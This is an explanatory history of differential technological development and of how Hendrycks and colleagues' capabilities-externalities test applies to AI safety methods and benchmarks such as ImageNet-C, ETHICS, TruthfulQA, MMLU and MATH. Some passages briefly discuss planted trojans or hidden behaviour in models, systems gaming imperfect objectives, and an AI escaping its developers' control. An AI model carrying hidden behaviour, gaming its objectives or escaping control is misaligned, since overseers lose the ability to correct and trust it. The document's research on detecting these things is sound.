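# How the capabilities-externalities test was extended from AI safety methods to benchmarks

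## Differential technological development and its application to AI, 2002–2020

AI safety research tries to make AI less likely to cause harm through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing aims their makers never intended. Some of this research produces methods, such as a way for a program to flag inputs unlike its training data. Much of the rest produces benchmarks. A researcher publishes a few thousand test questions with a scoring rule, and other groups report how their systems do. Developers tend to work on whatever the field measures. A system that improves on a safety test may have become more honest or more cautious, or it may have become better at everything. A researcher who publishes a safety test that developers then train towards may therefore have made AI safer or only more capable.

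A *benchmark* is a dataset or environment with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The *dataset* alone is the collection of examples, such as ten thousand captioned photographs. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to raise their systems' scores. *General capabilities* are broad abilities that help with many tasks, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and accuracy on typical tasks, as opposed to skill in one narrow application.

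Economists use *externality* for an effect on people outside a transaction, such as when a bakery's ovens warm the flat upstairs and the tenant neither asked for the heat nor pays for it. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used *capabilities externality* for an increase in general AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. They also wrote that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and get large communities working on them. If that is right, a benchmark's side effects could be large too.

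The worry is much older than this vocabulary. It goes back to a principle about the order in which technologies arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out when he was most worried about nanotechnology.

### Bostrom's principle of 2002

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the dangers that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which he called existential risks. He thought they differed from ordinary disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics because humanity has always managed those by trial and error, which is impossible with extinction.

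His policy argument starts from the premise that a ban will probably fail to stop a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, because the world contains many autonomous powers, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy ozone, but with other technologies a single breach could be fatal. His example is a self-replicating robot the size of a bacterium that feeds on organic matter. He judges it considerably easier to build than any defence against it, so the world would pass through a period of vulnerability. Once many parties share a technology or a secret, further spread is extremely hard to prevent.

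On these premises, people can still influence timing. Bostrom therefore proposed that people try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. He named this *differential technological development*.

Some invented dates show why the order matters. If the dangerous robot would arrive in year 12 on present trends and the defence in year 20, the world would be exposed for eight years. Delaying the robot by five years and bringing the defence forward by three would make both arrive in year 17, which would remove the exposure without permanently banning either technology. If governments instead slowed all research to half its speed, the robot would arrive in year 24 and the defence in year 40, doubling the exposure to 16 years.

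People who call for a halt to research ask whether a technology should exist at all, whereas Bostrom assumed that most technologies will exist eventually and asked what should be in place before they do. He also had reason to reject a general and permanent halt because his definition of existential disaster includes humanity surviving but never developing its potential. He was willing to restrict particular technologies to allow time to develop defences. The same paper contemplates limits on molecular assemblers, imposed by force as a last resort, until countermeasures are ready.

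He was too quick to dismiss bans, Nielsen (2024) thinks, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bans, like locks, can be worth having even if they don't stop everyone. Nielsen suggests that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that companies barely explored them, despite their commercial promise. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg examines a longer list of cases and finds no ban that was completely effective. He says bans have a chance when the infrastructure is large, costly and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides and enforces. Human reproductive cloning, for example, stayed rare largely because demand was so low. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties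 have a say. The US government tried to contain strong encryption in the 1990s but failed because code spreads too easily.

AI partly fits both descriptions. Training a leading model takes enormous, conspicuous data centres, but demand for AI is immense and a finished model is a file that others can copy. Bostrom's premise is weaker than he made it sound in 2002, but it isn't refuted, and there is still reason to pay attention to the order in which technologies are developed even if bans occasionally work.

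### What *Superintelligence* changed

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond human level, among the ways the world might end, but he also put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that it could advise on policy and would shorten the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nielsen points out that superintelligence would not necessarily shorten that gap, and would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that judgements about which technologies are protective follow the fears of the day. Around 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, and by 2024 this had reversed.

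In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made AI the central danger and revised the principle of differential technological development. He tied it to his technology completion conjecture, that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If so, policy can affect little besides the circumstances in which a technology arrives. Bostrom describes these as "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", in a passage reproduced in the forum essay *Differential technological development*. Governments and foundations can influence them most obviously through funding, by giving more to one field and less to another. Bostrom's 2002 wording of the principle covered dangerous and beneficial technologies in general, while the 2014 wording gives special weight to those that raise or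 lower existential risk.

The book also applied the principle to components of AI, where the results are less obvious. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013, later updated), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, set out Bostrom's reasons for doubting that faster computer chips are harmless. Faster hardware may bring general AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. It may favour brute-force methods, whose workings are harder to understand. It lowers the cost of entry, so more parties can join a race. It can also create a "computing overhang", a stock of unused computing power that makes progress abrupt once somebody finds the right software. Tomasik was less sure about the brute-force argument, since a simulated human brain is a brute-force design that might be comparatively easy to control.

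Bostrom discussed a counter-argument he called "second-guessing", which holds that people will not take a risk seriously until they see the technology working, so careful people should advance it now, while it is still weak. Both Bostrom and Tomasik were sceptical. Tomasik wrote that the argument can justify any speed, since one can argue for slowing down to leave time for reflection or for hurrying so that others notice the danger while it is manageable. Anyone who publishes a hard test to show the world how able AI systems have become is relying on a milder version of this argument, and should explain why the value of the warning outweighs the harm of advancing AI.

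### From technologies to ideas

In 2012, two writers on AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, restated the principle to cover knowledge as well as technology. Their paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" proposed *differential intellectual progress*, defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, this means that work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace work on capability. The restated principle also covers benchmarks, which are hardly technologies in the way that vaccines and robots are.

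*Differential intellectual progress*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for safety researchers), argues that a safe general AI requires both the capability and a theory of how to make it safe, while a dangerous one requires only the capability. Anything that brings general AI nearer, including general progress in the field, therefore raises the risk, at least if no safety work comes with it.

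A little arithmetic makes the condition clearer. Let C be the year in which dangerously capable AI arrives and S the year in which adequate safety methods do. The world wants S to come first, so the margin of safety is C − S. A piece of research that brings safety forward by s years and capability forward by c years changes that margin by s − c. Pure capability work has s at zero and shrinks the margin. Safety work with no side effects has c at zero and widens it. But plenty of safety work moves both dates, and then everything depends on which moves further. The researcher's good intentions appear nowhere in the sum. (The model is crude: nobody finishes safety on a given date, and both numbers are guesses.)

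Tomasik applied the idea well beyond AI. He contrasted technology with wisdom, which for him included philosophical reflection, social science, tolerance and institutions for cooperation. As a rough rule, he thought that faster technology does net harm and faster social science does net good. He imagined people in the Middle Ages racing to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved along the way, but less than they actually did over the several centuries that followed. On this view, progress should be judged by how much wisdom a society gains per unit of technological power, so a society can gain wisdom quickly and still do badly if its technology advances too fast.

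He acknowledged exceptions. The internet spreads wisdom as well as engineering knowledge, and education speeds up both. Economic growth pays for research into dangerous things, but it also seems to encourage trade, democracy and long-term thinking. If only thoughtful people slowed down, the result could be harmful, because less careful people would develop the technology first. He concluded that averages over whole categories can guide funding policy, but that a particular project needs its own analysis. By that standard, the word "safety" in a benchmark's title is weak evidence of the benchmark's effects.

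### The formulation of 2022

For two decades the principle circulated mostly among people who already worried about existential risk. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted it for governments and research funders. They took climate policy as their model, because states have deliberately advanced low-emission energy ahead of its rivals. They asked decision-makers to consider a whole portfolio of technologies and change the order in which they are developed, so that some can reduce the risks of others.

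In a summary of their paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four categories of technology. *Risk-increasing technologies* do harm gradually or could cause a catastrophe. *Safety technologies* modify a risk-increasing technology so that it does less damage, as carbon capture does on a coal plant. *Defensive technologies* protect people from the dangerous thing without changing it. *Substitute technologies* deliver similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. The scheme works only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and alter its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues judge both to be "sometimes viable".

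The authors made more modest claims for the idea over time. They first offered it as a principle of responsible innovation. The revised abstract of 2023 presented it as one way to generate options, which decision-makers should then weigh more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name.

Sandberg, a co-author, explained in more detail where acceleration works. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, so the effect of early subsidies compounded, and five doublings cut the price by about two thirds. Engineers are building post-quantum encryption now because a future quantum computer could break most present codes. This may be the clearest case for acceleration, since the threat is definite and the remedy acts on it directly. Sandberg warns that the approach works less well where effects are indirect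 or the technology is general-purpose. AI is general-purpose, and a benchmark's effects are indirect because it changes AI systems only through what developers do in response. The closest thing to a benchmark in his scheme is a tool for monitoring compliance, which he counts as a safety technology.

He also draws attention to who decides. If any one actor can bring something about, one who misjudges its effects can do so too. Suppose twenty groups each consider releasing something harmful, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. With protective technology, the ability to act alone is helpful, since one far-sighted funder can get the work done even if others hesitate. A single group can also publish a benchmark, so both the risk and the benefit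 apply to benchmarks.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to differential technological development is that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology well enough to steer it, and the record of such predictions is poor. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* reports a more general doubt within "progress studies", a movement that aims to speed up scientific and economic advance. People in the movement tend to regard the long-run future as unknowable and beyond deliberate control, and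 they decline to put probabilities on it.

Sandberg, who tells both of those stories even though they weaken his own case, replies that unreliable foresight is still useful. Foresight works better when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, such as the energy of a nuclear reaction. It also works better when progress is incremental or diffusion is slow, because people can then extrapolate from earlier versions. For example, he says, anyone who had watched language models improve could predict that they would help with scams. His argument is persuasive for near and direct effects, but much less so for the long chains of consequence that interested Bostrom. It also faces the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can shape a technology most easily while it is young, when few of those affected have heard of it.

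Even good predictions would not settle every case, because one technology can be both protective and dangerous. One of Nielsen's five examples is a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but may make nuclear war more likely, because a country that no longer fears retaliation can strike first. Vaccines protect people, but a state could also develop one alongside a biological weapon to spare its own troops. Brain–computer interfaces might help humans keep up with AI, or might give companies and governments access to people's minds. Geoengineering could cool the planet but also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often find it obvious how to classify a technology, yet disagree about the answer. He doubts whether differential technological development is "well enough defined to be a useful category". Like others, he also thinks some AI safety work has plausibly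 brought superintelligence nearer, so the same ambiguity arises in a field meant to be protective.

Nielsen keeps the idea. Fire-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and for harder cases he recommends that independent people from different backgrounds re-evaluate them repeatedly. That seems right, and it means that the label has to apply to a particular piece of work at a particular time, and that somebody has to be able to withdraw it. Even correctly labelled defences may not suffice, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on faster defence while leaving AI lightly regulated, because the defences would have to work in every domain where a catastrophe could start, although it allows that they might avert some of the risks.

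Slowing science would also delay cures, and it may not improve security. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a small model to show why. Large organisations have the newest capabilities, which grow at a rate g each year, and small groups lag T years behind. If the defenders are large and the attackers small, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is proportional to (1 + g)^T, which rises with g. With a ten-year lag, this factor is 1.22 at 2% growth and 1.48 at 4%. If AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they used to lack, the factor becomes 1 / [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]. At x = ½ the two figures drop to 1.10 and 1.19, so faster science still helps the defenders, but much less. The model is weaker when the threat is AI itself, because it assumes that the threat always lags behind. An AI system that escaped its developers' control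 would be at the frontier, so faster growth would give nobody a lead over it.

Waiting also carries risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs them by distinguishing *state risk*, which accumulates for every year the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from *step risk*, which comes with a single transition such as the creation of superintelligence. AI is probably the largest step risk, so an extra year of preparation may lower the total risk even if nobody slows the other dangerous technologies. But alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, presumably has diminishing returns, so at some point another year of it removes less risk than the year adds through, for example, progress towards self-replicating nanotechnology. The best delay is therefore finite, and a delay of centuries would probably be a mistake.

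Economists have since analyzed the value of waiting more formally. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the main reason to scale up a technology slowly is that society learns whether it is harmful before the stakes are high. A second reason the model allows for is that a harmful technology may become safe as people build institutions and remedies, at a rate that stays the same or falls as the technology spreads. On this account, a pause is worth more if somebody uses it to learn or to make the technology safer. This roughly matches Bostrom's principle, which never recommended slowness for its own sake.

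### Three questions to ask of a benchmark

Most of these authors wrote about machines or whole fields of knowledge, whereas a benchmark is a measuring instrument that other people use for their own purposes. Whether releasing one widens or narrows the margin of safety depends on three things that can be checked for each benchmark. The first is whether the release gives developers code, data or training environments they did not already have. The second is whether raising the score requires, for example, making a system more honest, or whether a larger model trained on more text would do just as well. The third is how closely scores track general capability, which can be tested by checking whether the existing models with the most knowledge and the best reasoning also score highest, regardless of what their developers did about safety.

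## What safety researchers built and asked for before the test was written down, 2019–2021

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers worried about AI risk published some of the field's best-known benchmarks. Many came from a group around Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, who later co-wrote the capabilities-externalities test. The group built some datasets to measure a safety property and others to measure general ability, in one case a month apart. The scores below are from the first systems tested, and today's systems are far stronger.

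### Datasets meant to measure safety

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, long the standard test for classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by distorting ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. They wanted to show which classifiers are preferable where mistakes are dangerous, and to stop researchers from choosing distortions that made their own methods look better. A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of slightly changing images, and its score depends on how often a classifier changes its answer within a sequence.

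A classifier that recognises more objects in clear photographs will usually recognise more in foggy ones too, even if fog bothers it just as much as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore reported two scores. For the ordinary one, they divided a classifier's error rate on damaged images by that of AlexNet, an older network that served as the yardstick. For the relative one, they first subtracted each network's error rate on clean images:

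relative error = (E_damaged − E_clean) / (A_damaged − A_clean)

Here E is the classifier's error rate and A is AlexNet's. In an invented example, AlexNet gets 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones wrong, while a newer network gets 20% and 62% wrong. The newer network's ordinary score is 62/80, or 0.78, which looks like clear progress over AlexNet's 1. Its relative score is 42/40, or 1.05, because fog raises its error rate by 42 percentage points and AlexNet's by 40.

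The real results were similar. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the ordinary corruption score, averaged over all 15 types of damage, fell from 100 to 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had barely changed, and their chart suggests that it had declined. So in 2019 researchers already had a way to remove the effect of general ability from a safety score, at least where the same task exists with and without the hazard.

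*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that fool image classifiers. The team downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and deleted every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained, and the team eventually chose 80 by hand. They estimated that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121, a common network not used for the filtering, scored about 2%. The paper also introduced ImageNet-O, which has 2,000 images of things outside a classifier's categories. A trustworthy classifier should be less confident about these than about familiar objects, but the networks' confidence scores barely separated the two.

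The team also tried to raise the scores. Ten times as much training data added less than 10% to accuracy on ImageNet-A. Better network designs helped more, and the team called them a promising path to robustness. But better designs are also ordinary progress in computer vision, so a developer could raise its score on this safety benchmark by doing capability research it would have done anyway.

The next datasets tested language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it. ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, has more than 130,000 examples in five tasks:

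- **Justice:** decide whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable.
- **Deontology (the ethics of rules and duties):** decide whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable.
- **Virtue ethics:** decide whether a character in a scenario shows a given trait.
- **Utilitarianism:** decide which of two situations is more pleasant.
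- **Commonsense morality:** decide whether a narrator did something clearly wrong.

Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios, and the team discarded any that other workers disagreed about, so the dataset avoids real dilemmas. In the first three tasks, a model gets credit for a group of related examples only if it answers all of them correctly. The best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder version, compared with 24.2% for guessing. In one of the more extreme errors, a model trained to score situations by how pleasant they are gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher score than a severe car accident.

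Hendrycks and colleagues justified the work on safety grounds, saying that nobody could yet measure a system's grasp of general human values and that such knowledge might one day be used to steer chatbots or restrain systems that act on their own. They meant the dataset "to measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", so they made it large enough to test what a model had learned from its general training but too small to teach ethics reliably. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for it.

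That is a sensible way to keep a test valid, but it leaves developers to rely on general training for a higher score. BERT-large averaged 56.1% on ETHICS. RoBERTa-large, a later model with much the same design but trained on about ten times as much text, averaged 68.0%. Both were also trained on the same ETHICS examples. Larger models with more training data did better overall, as one would expect on a test of general ability.

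*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. A language model learns to imitate what people write, so a model that imitates better may also reproduce their mistakes more closely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered that mirrors are made of glass, while the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

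Human judges rated the best model truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked whether answers were informative. The best model's answers were both truthful and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person.

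There is an obvious objection. The authors had tried out many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. A test assembled from one model's mistakes will make that model look bad. They had some good replies:

- A separate family of models, which they had not used to filter questions, also got worse with size.
- Rewording the questions made little difference.
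- When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests.

The trivia questions play roughly the part that clean photographs play for ImageNet-C.

In 2021, there was good evidence that size alone would not raise TruthfulQA scores, but only for models trained to imitate web text. Larger models were already more informative, and Lin and colleagues thought scale would help when combined with other techniques, such as further training on truthful answers. In their impact statement, they considered whether someone could use the questions to build a deceptive model, which they thought unlikely, but did not discuss whether work on the benchmark would make models more capable in general.

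### Datasets meant to measure general ability

A month after ETHICS, much the same team released MMLU, which became one of the standard measures of language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Many were practice questions for real exams. Guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on question-answering, scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

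"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" gave the shortcomings of existing tests as the reason for building the MMLU benchmark. Models had reached roughly human scores on earlier language tests within about a year of the tests' release, yet plainly did not understand language as well as people do. Models had also read far more about specialised subjects than any existing test covered. The researchers hoped that MMLU would be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

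Models did especially badly on professional law and on moral scenarios, some of which came from ETHICS. Hendrycks and colleagues also made a safety argument, writing that high performance on these subjects is crucial if future systems are to share human values, and that researchers should especially aim to raise it. A system does need to know what the law forbids to obey it reliably, but that knowledge doesn't ensure that it will. The headline score also covers all 57 subjects, so developers who try to raise it get credit for gains in chemistry and marketing as well.

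*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, such as counting the ways to choose two marbles from a set. A program checks whether the final answer matches the correct one, ignoring trivial differences in formatting. The first models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

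"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced a test of problem-solving and said that solving the dataset would have profound practical and intellectual significance. The paper says little about safety, though it suggests that step-by-step solutions could make a model's answers easier to interpret, and it checks whether a model's confidence could reveal its errors. Extrapolating from the models of the day, it estimates that reaching 40% accuracy through size alone would take about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3 had 175 billion, or about 10^11. The paper calls on the research community to develop new algorithms instead.

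Along with the test, the MATH team released 7,500 training problems with worked solutions and a separate 23-gigabyte training collection called AMPS. AMPS contains over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million that the team generated by computer. Training on it allowed a small model to match one 130 times larger, though both got only about 5% of the test problems right. The release therefore clearly gave developers something they lacked. Calling this effect an externality would be odd, because the team was openly trying to improve mathematical ability.

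By April 2026, researchers were testing leading models on much harder problems. *MathNet* (2026), a collection of 30,676 Olympiad-level problems, reports a score of 78.4% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. No one can tell from scores alone how much of the models' progress MATH caused.

### The agenda of September 2021

The group's broader programme appeared in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. They defined ML (machine learning) safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. They urged people to start early, arguing that early in development engineers make most of the decisions that determine a system's safety, and that competition tempts companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with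 the 737 MAX.

The agenda has four areas. *Robustness* means withstanding hazards, including deliberate attacks and events unlike anything in training. *Monitoring* means detecting hazards, for example by flagging unusual inputs, checking that a model's stated confidence is accurate, or finding hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted. *Alignment* means getting systems to pursue human values that are hard to specify, without exploiting flaws in how people wrote them down. *Systemic safety* means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by governments. The agenda calls for progress on all four, since each layer of protection can catch hazards that another misses.

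Hendrycks and colleagues asked for new tests in each area. For robustness, they wanted benchmarks with extreme and unusual events, including ones that people find difficult, and simulated worlds in which random shocks cause irreversible changes. For monitoring, they proposed a constantly updated set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as running malicious code or writing convincing falsehoods. They also suggested planting hidden behaviour in models to see whether detectors catch it. For alignment, they wanted environments in which systems face realistic moral choices, a line of work that already included Jiminy Cricket, a set of text-based games. For systemic safety, they suggested testing forecasting systems on pivotal historical events, using only information from before each event.

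They started from existing datasets. They cited ImageNet-C as a robustness benchmark to build on, ETHICS for learning human values, and TruthfulQA for the finding that larger models repeat more misconceptions. They even cited MMLU under alignment, where they wrote that models should learn the law. But they warned that sociopaths are aware of morality and don't act on it, and that concern applies to any benchmark of moral or legal knowledge.

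Hendrycks and colleagues described their agenda as a revised and expanded successor to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems. They also pointed to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020), by Andrew Critch, a co-author of ETHICS, and David Krueger. They called ARCHES an extensive commentary on research directions that also discusses safety with multiple stakeholders.

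### How the agenda chose its problems

An appendix rates twelve problems from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. For importance, one dot means that progress on the problem reduces the risk of catastrophes, two dots mean that it directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and three dots mean that it directly reduces the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes. For neglectedness, one dot means that the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and three dots mean that few papers address it. For tractability, one dot means that even a large effort would probably achieve little for now, and three dots mean that easy progress is available. The table gives the dots as numbers.

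| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare, extreme events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Deliberate attacks | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring | Accurate and honest outputs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden functionality | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Learning human values | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Turning values into action | 2 | 2 | 3 |
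| Alignment | Gaming of imperfect objectives | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Clarifying values | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision-making | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Hendrycks and colleagues called their dot ratings a rough sketch and did not total them. Anomaly detection and cybersecurity have the highest totals, with eight dots each. The ratings cover how much risk a line of work would reduce, how few people are doing it and how easily it would progress, but not any risk the work might add.

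Under informed decision-making, the paper proposed forecasting systems that combine more information than human forecasters can and predict events more accurately. It warned that officials might rely on these systems too heavily or take bigger risks because of them, but it did not mention that prediction is itself a general capability.

The 2021 agenda does not use the term "capabilities externalities" or ask researchers to measure how much their work advances general capabilities. It uses "externalities" only for harms that corporations impose on others. It does consider one kind of spillover, which is that cybersecurity research could help attackers. It predicts that attack and defence will become less interchangeable, and so recommends techniques that are "clearly defensive". This is close to Bostrom's principle of speeding up protective technologies, but the concern is not about making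 AI more capable in general.

The agenda comes closest to the later test in its introduction, where it focuses on "cases where greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety" and on problems likely to get harder during the decade for other reasons. This rule favours problems that ordinary progress will not solve. TruthfulQA fitted it well in 2021, because larger models repeated more misconceptions. Larger models did better on ETHICS, so that benchmark was a poor fit, at least as a measure of moral knowledge.

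However, the rule concerns how capability growth affects safety, and externalities are the effects of safety work on capability. A problem can therefore satisfy the rule and still have solutions with large externalities. For example, Lin and colleagues suggested that language models might become more truthful if they could look up information, but that ability also makes a model better at most other jobs.

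Hendrycks later co-wrote a forum post that goes through many of the same problems. For each one, it covers separately how much general progress would help with safety and how much work on the problem would add to general capabilities. According to the post, the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. That explains why the paper plays down existential risk, but it doesn't show whether Hendrycks and his coauthors were already worried about capabilities externalities in 2021.

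## The test as stated for safety methods in 2022

In 2022 Hendrycks addressed the risk that safety work itself might add, which the 2021 agenda had left out. He and Thomas Woodside wrote a series of forum posts, listed as *Pragmatic AI Safety* on his Alignment Forum profile, where he posts as Dan H. He also wrote an academic paper to supplement the series, "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", with Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois. Hendrycks and Woodside introduced the phrase "capability externalities test" in the posts, almost in passing, for something that a line of research can pass or fail. The paper gives the fuller procedure.

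Hendrycks and Woodside worried about side effects partly because they wanted to draw large numbers of ordinary machine-learning researchers into safety. A dozen people who slightly advance capabilities while studying safety probably do little harm, but thousands doing the same might bring about dangerous systems faster than they made them safe. Hendrycks and Woodside also didn't trust researchers to judge their own side effects by intuition, so they wanted measurements.

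### General capabilities

Whether a piece of work has a capabilities externality depends on what counts as a general capability. Hendrycks and Woodside included prediction, classification, state estimation (working out the condition of something from partial observations), generation, data compression, reasoning, planning, research, optimisation, sequential decision-making, and learning with or without labelled data. They also included efficiency, scalability, executing clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness, internet access, pursuing open-ended goals, and recursive self-improvement (a system repeatedly making itself more capable). They left out skills that serve a single application, such as climate modelling.

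Hendrycks and Mazeika gave a shorter description: accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments, reasoning on typical problems, "and so on". They wrote "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems, including absurd ones. So "general" has to mean general across the kinds of problems people want solved.

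The long list of capabilities includes helpfulness and instruction following, although many people in the field describe training a chatbot for either as alignment work. Under this definition, such training is capabilities research, whatever the team's aim. Much of the later disagreement about the test goes back to these entries.

### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't think capabilities were bad in themselves. A more intelligent model can avoid more failures, but it can also do more damage, or serve a malicious user better. They borrowed a distinction from moral philosophy between intellectual virtues, such as curiosity and rigour, and moral virtues, such as honesty and kindness. An agent can have many intellectual virtues and few moral ones. Greater general capability therefore has a mixed effect on safety, so a researcher who wants to be sure of having improved safety needs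 evidence other than a gain in capability.

The diagram plots a safety metric against general capabilities. A researcher starts from model A and tries to raise the safety metric. Models B and C both score higher on safety than A. B is exactly as capable as A, but C is more capable, and the increase in capabilities from A to C is the capabilities externality. B is more clearly an improvement on A, because C's extra intelligence could cause harm that the safety metric doesn't measure, so C may not be safer overall. A leaderboard would rank B and C equally if they had the same safety score.

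Cases like model C are easy to find. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, makes models more accurate with less data. It also makes them more robust and better at detecting anomalies. Pretraining, the broad first stage of a model's training, has similar effects. A system with a better internal model of the world is less likely to cause unintended effects, but is also better able to achieve its goals. One that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes, but it can also carry out more ambitious plans. Researchers developed self-supervised learning and pretraining mainly to make models more capable, so a safety metric can improve a lot without anyone trying to improve safety.

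### The two measurements

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended two steps to anyone with a new safety method:

1. Measure how much the method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy when somebody is deliberately trying to fool the model.
2. Measure what the method does to a correlate of general capability, meaning a score that tends to rise when a system gets better at most things. Their examples are accuracy on ImageNet, for systems that classify images, and reward in Atari video games, for systems that learn to act.

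A researcher can use both numbers to judge whether the method improved the balance between safety and capabilities or, by a more cautious standard, whether it left capabilities roughly unchanged. Authors could report the answer on the paper's x-risk sheet, a questionnaire about how their work relates to existential risk.

In later forum comments, Dan H explained how he would judge whether safety progress is differential. If work improves a safety property, that is some evidence in its favour, but it doesn't establish that the progress is differential. If the work also improves something highly indicative of general capabilities, that counts against it. If it mainly affects the safety property and leaves such indicators of general capabilities alone, there is reasonable evidence that it is differential. He gave two examples that looked good by this standard. Transparency research, which tries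 to make the inner workings of models understandable, had so far not affected general capabilities. Research on trojans, the hidden behaviours that an attacker can plant in a model, did not seem to make models better at coding.

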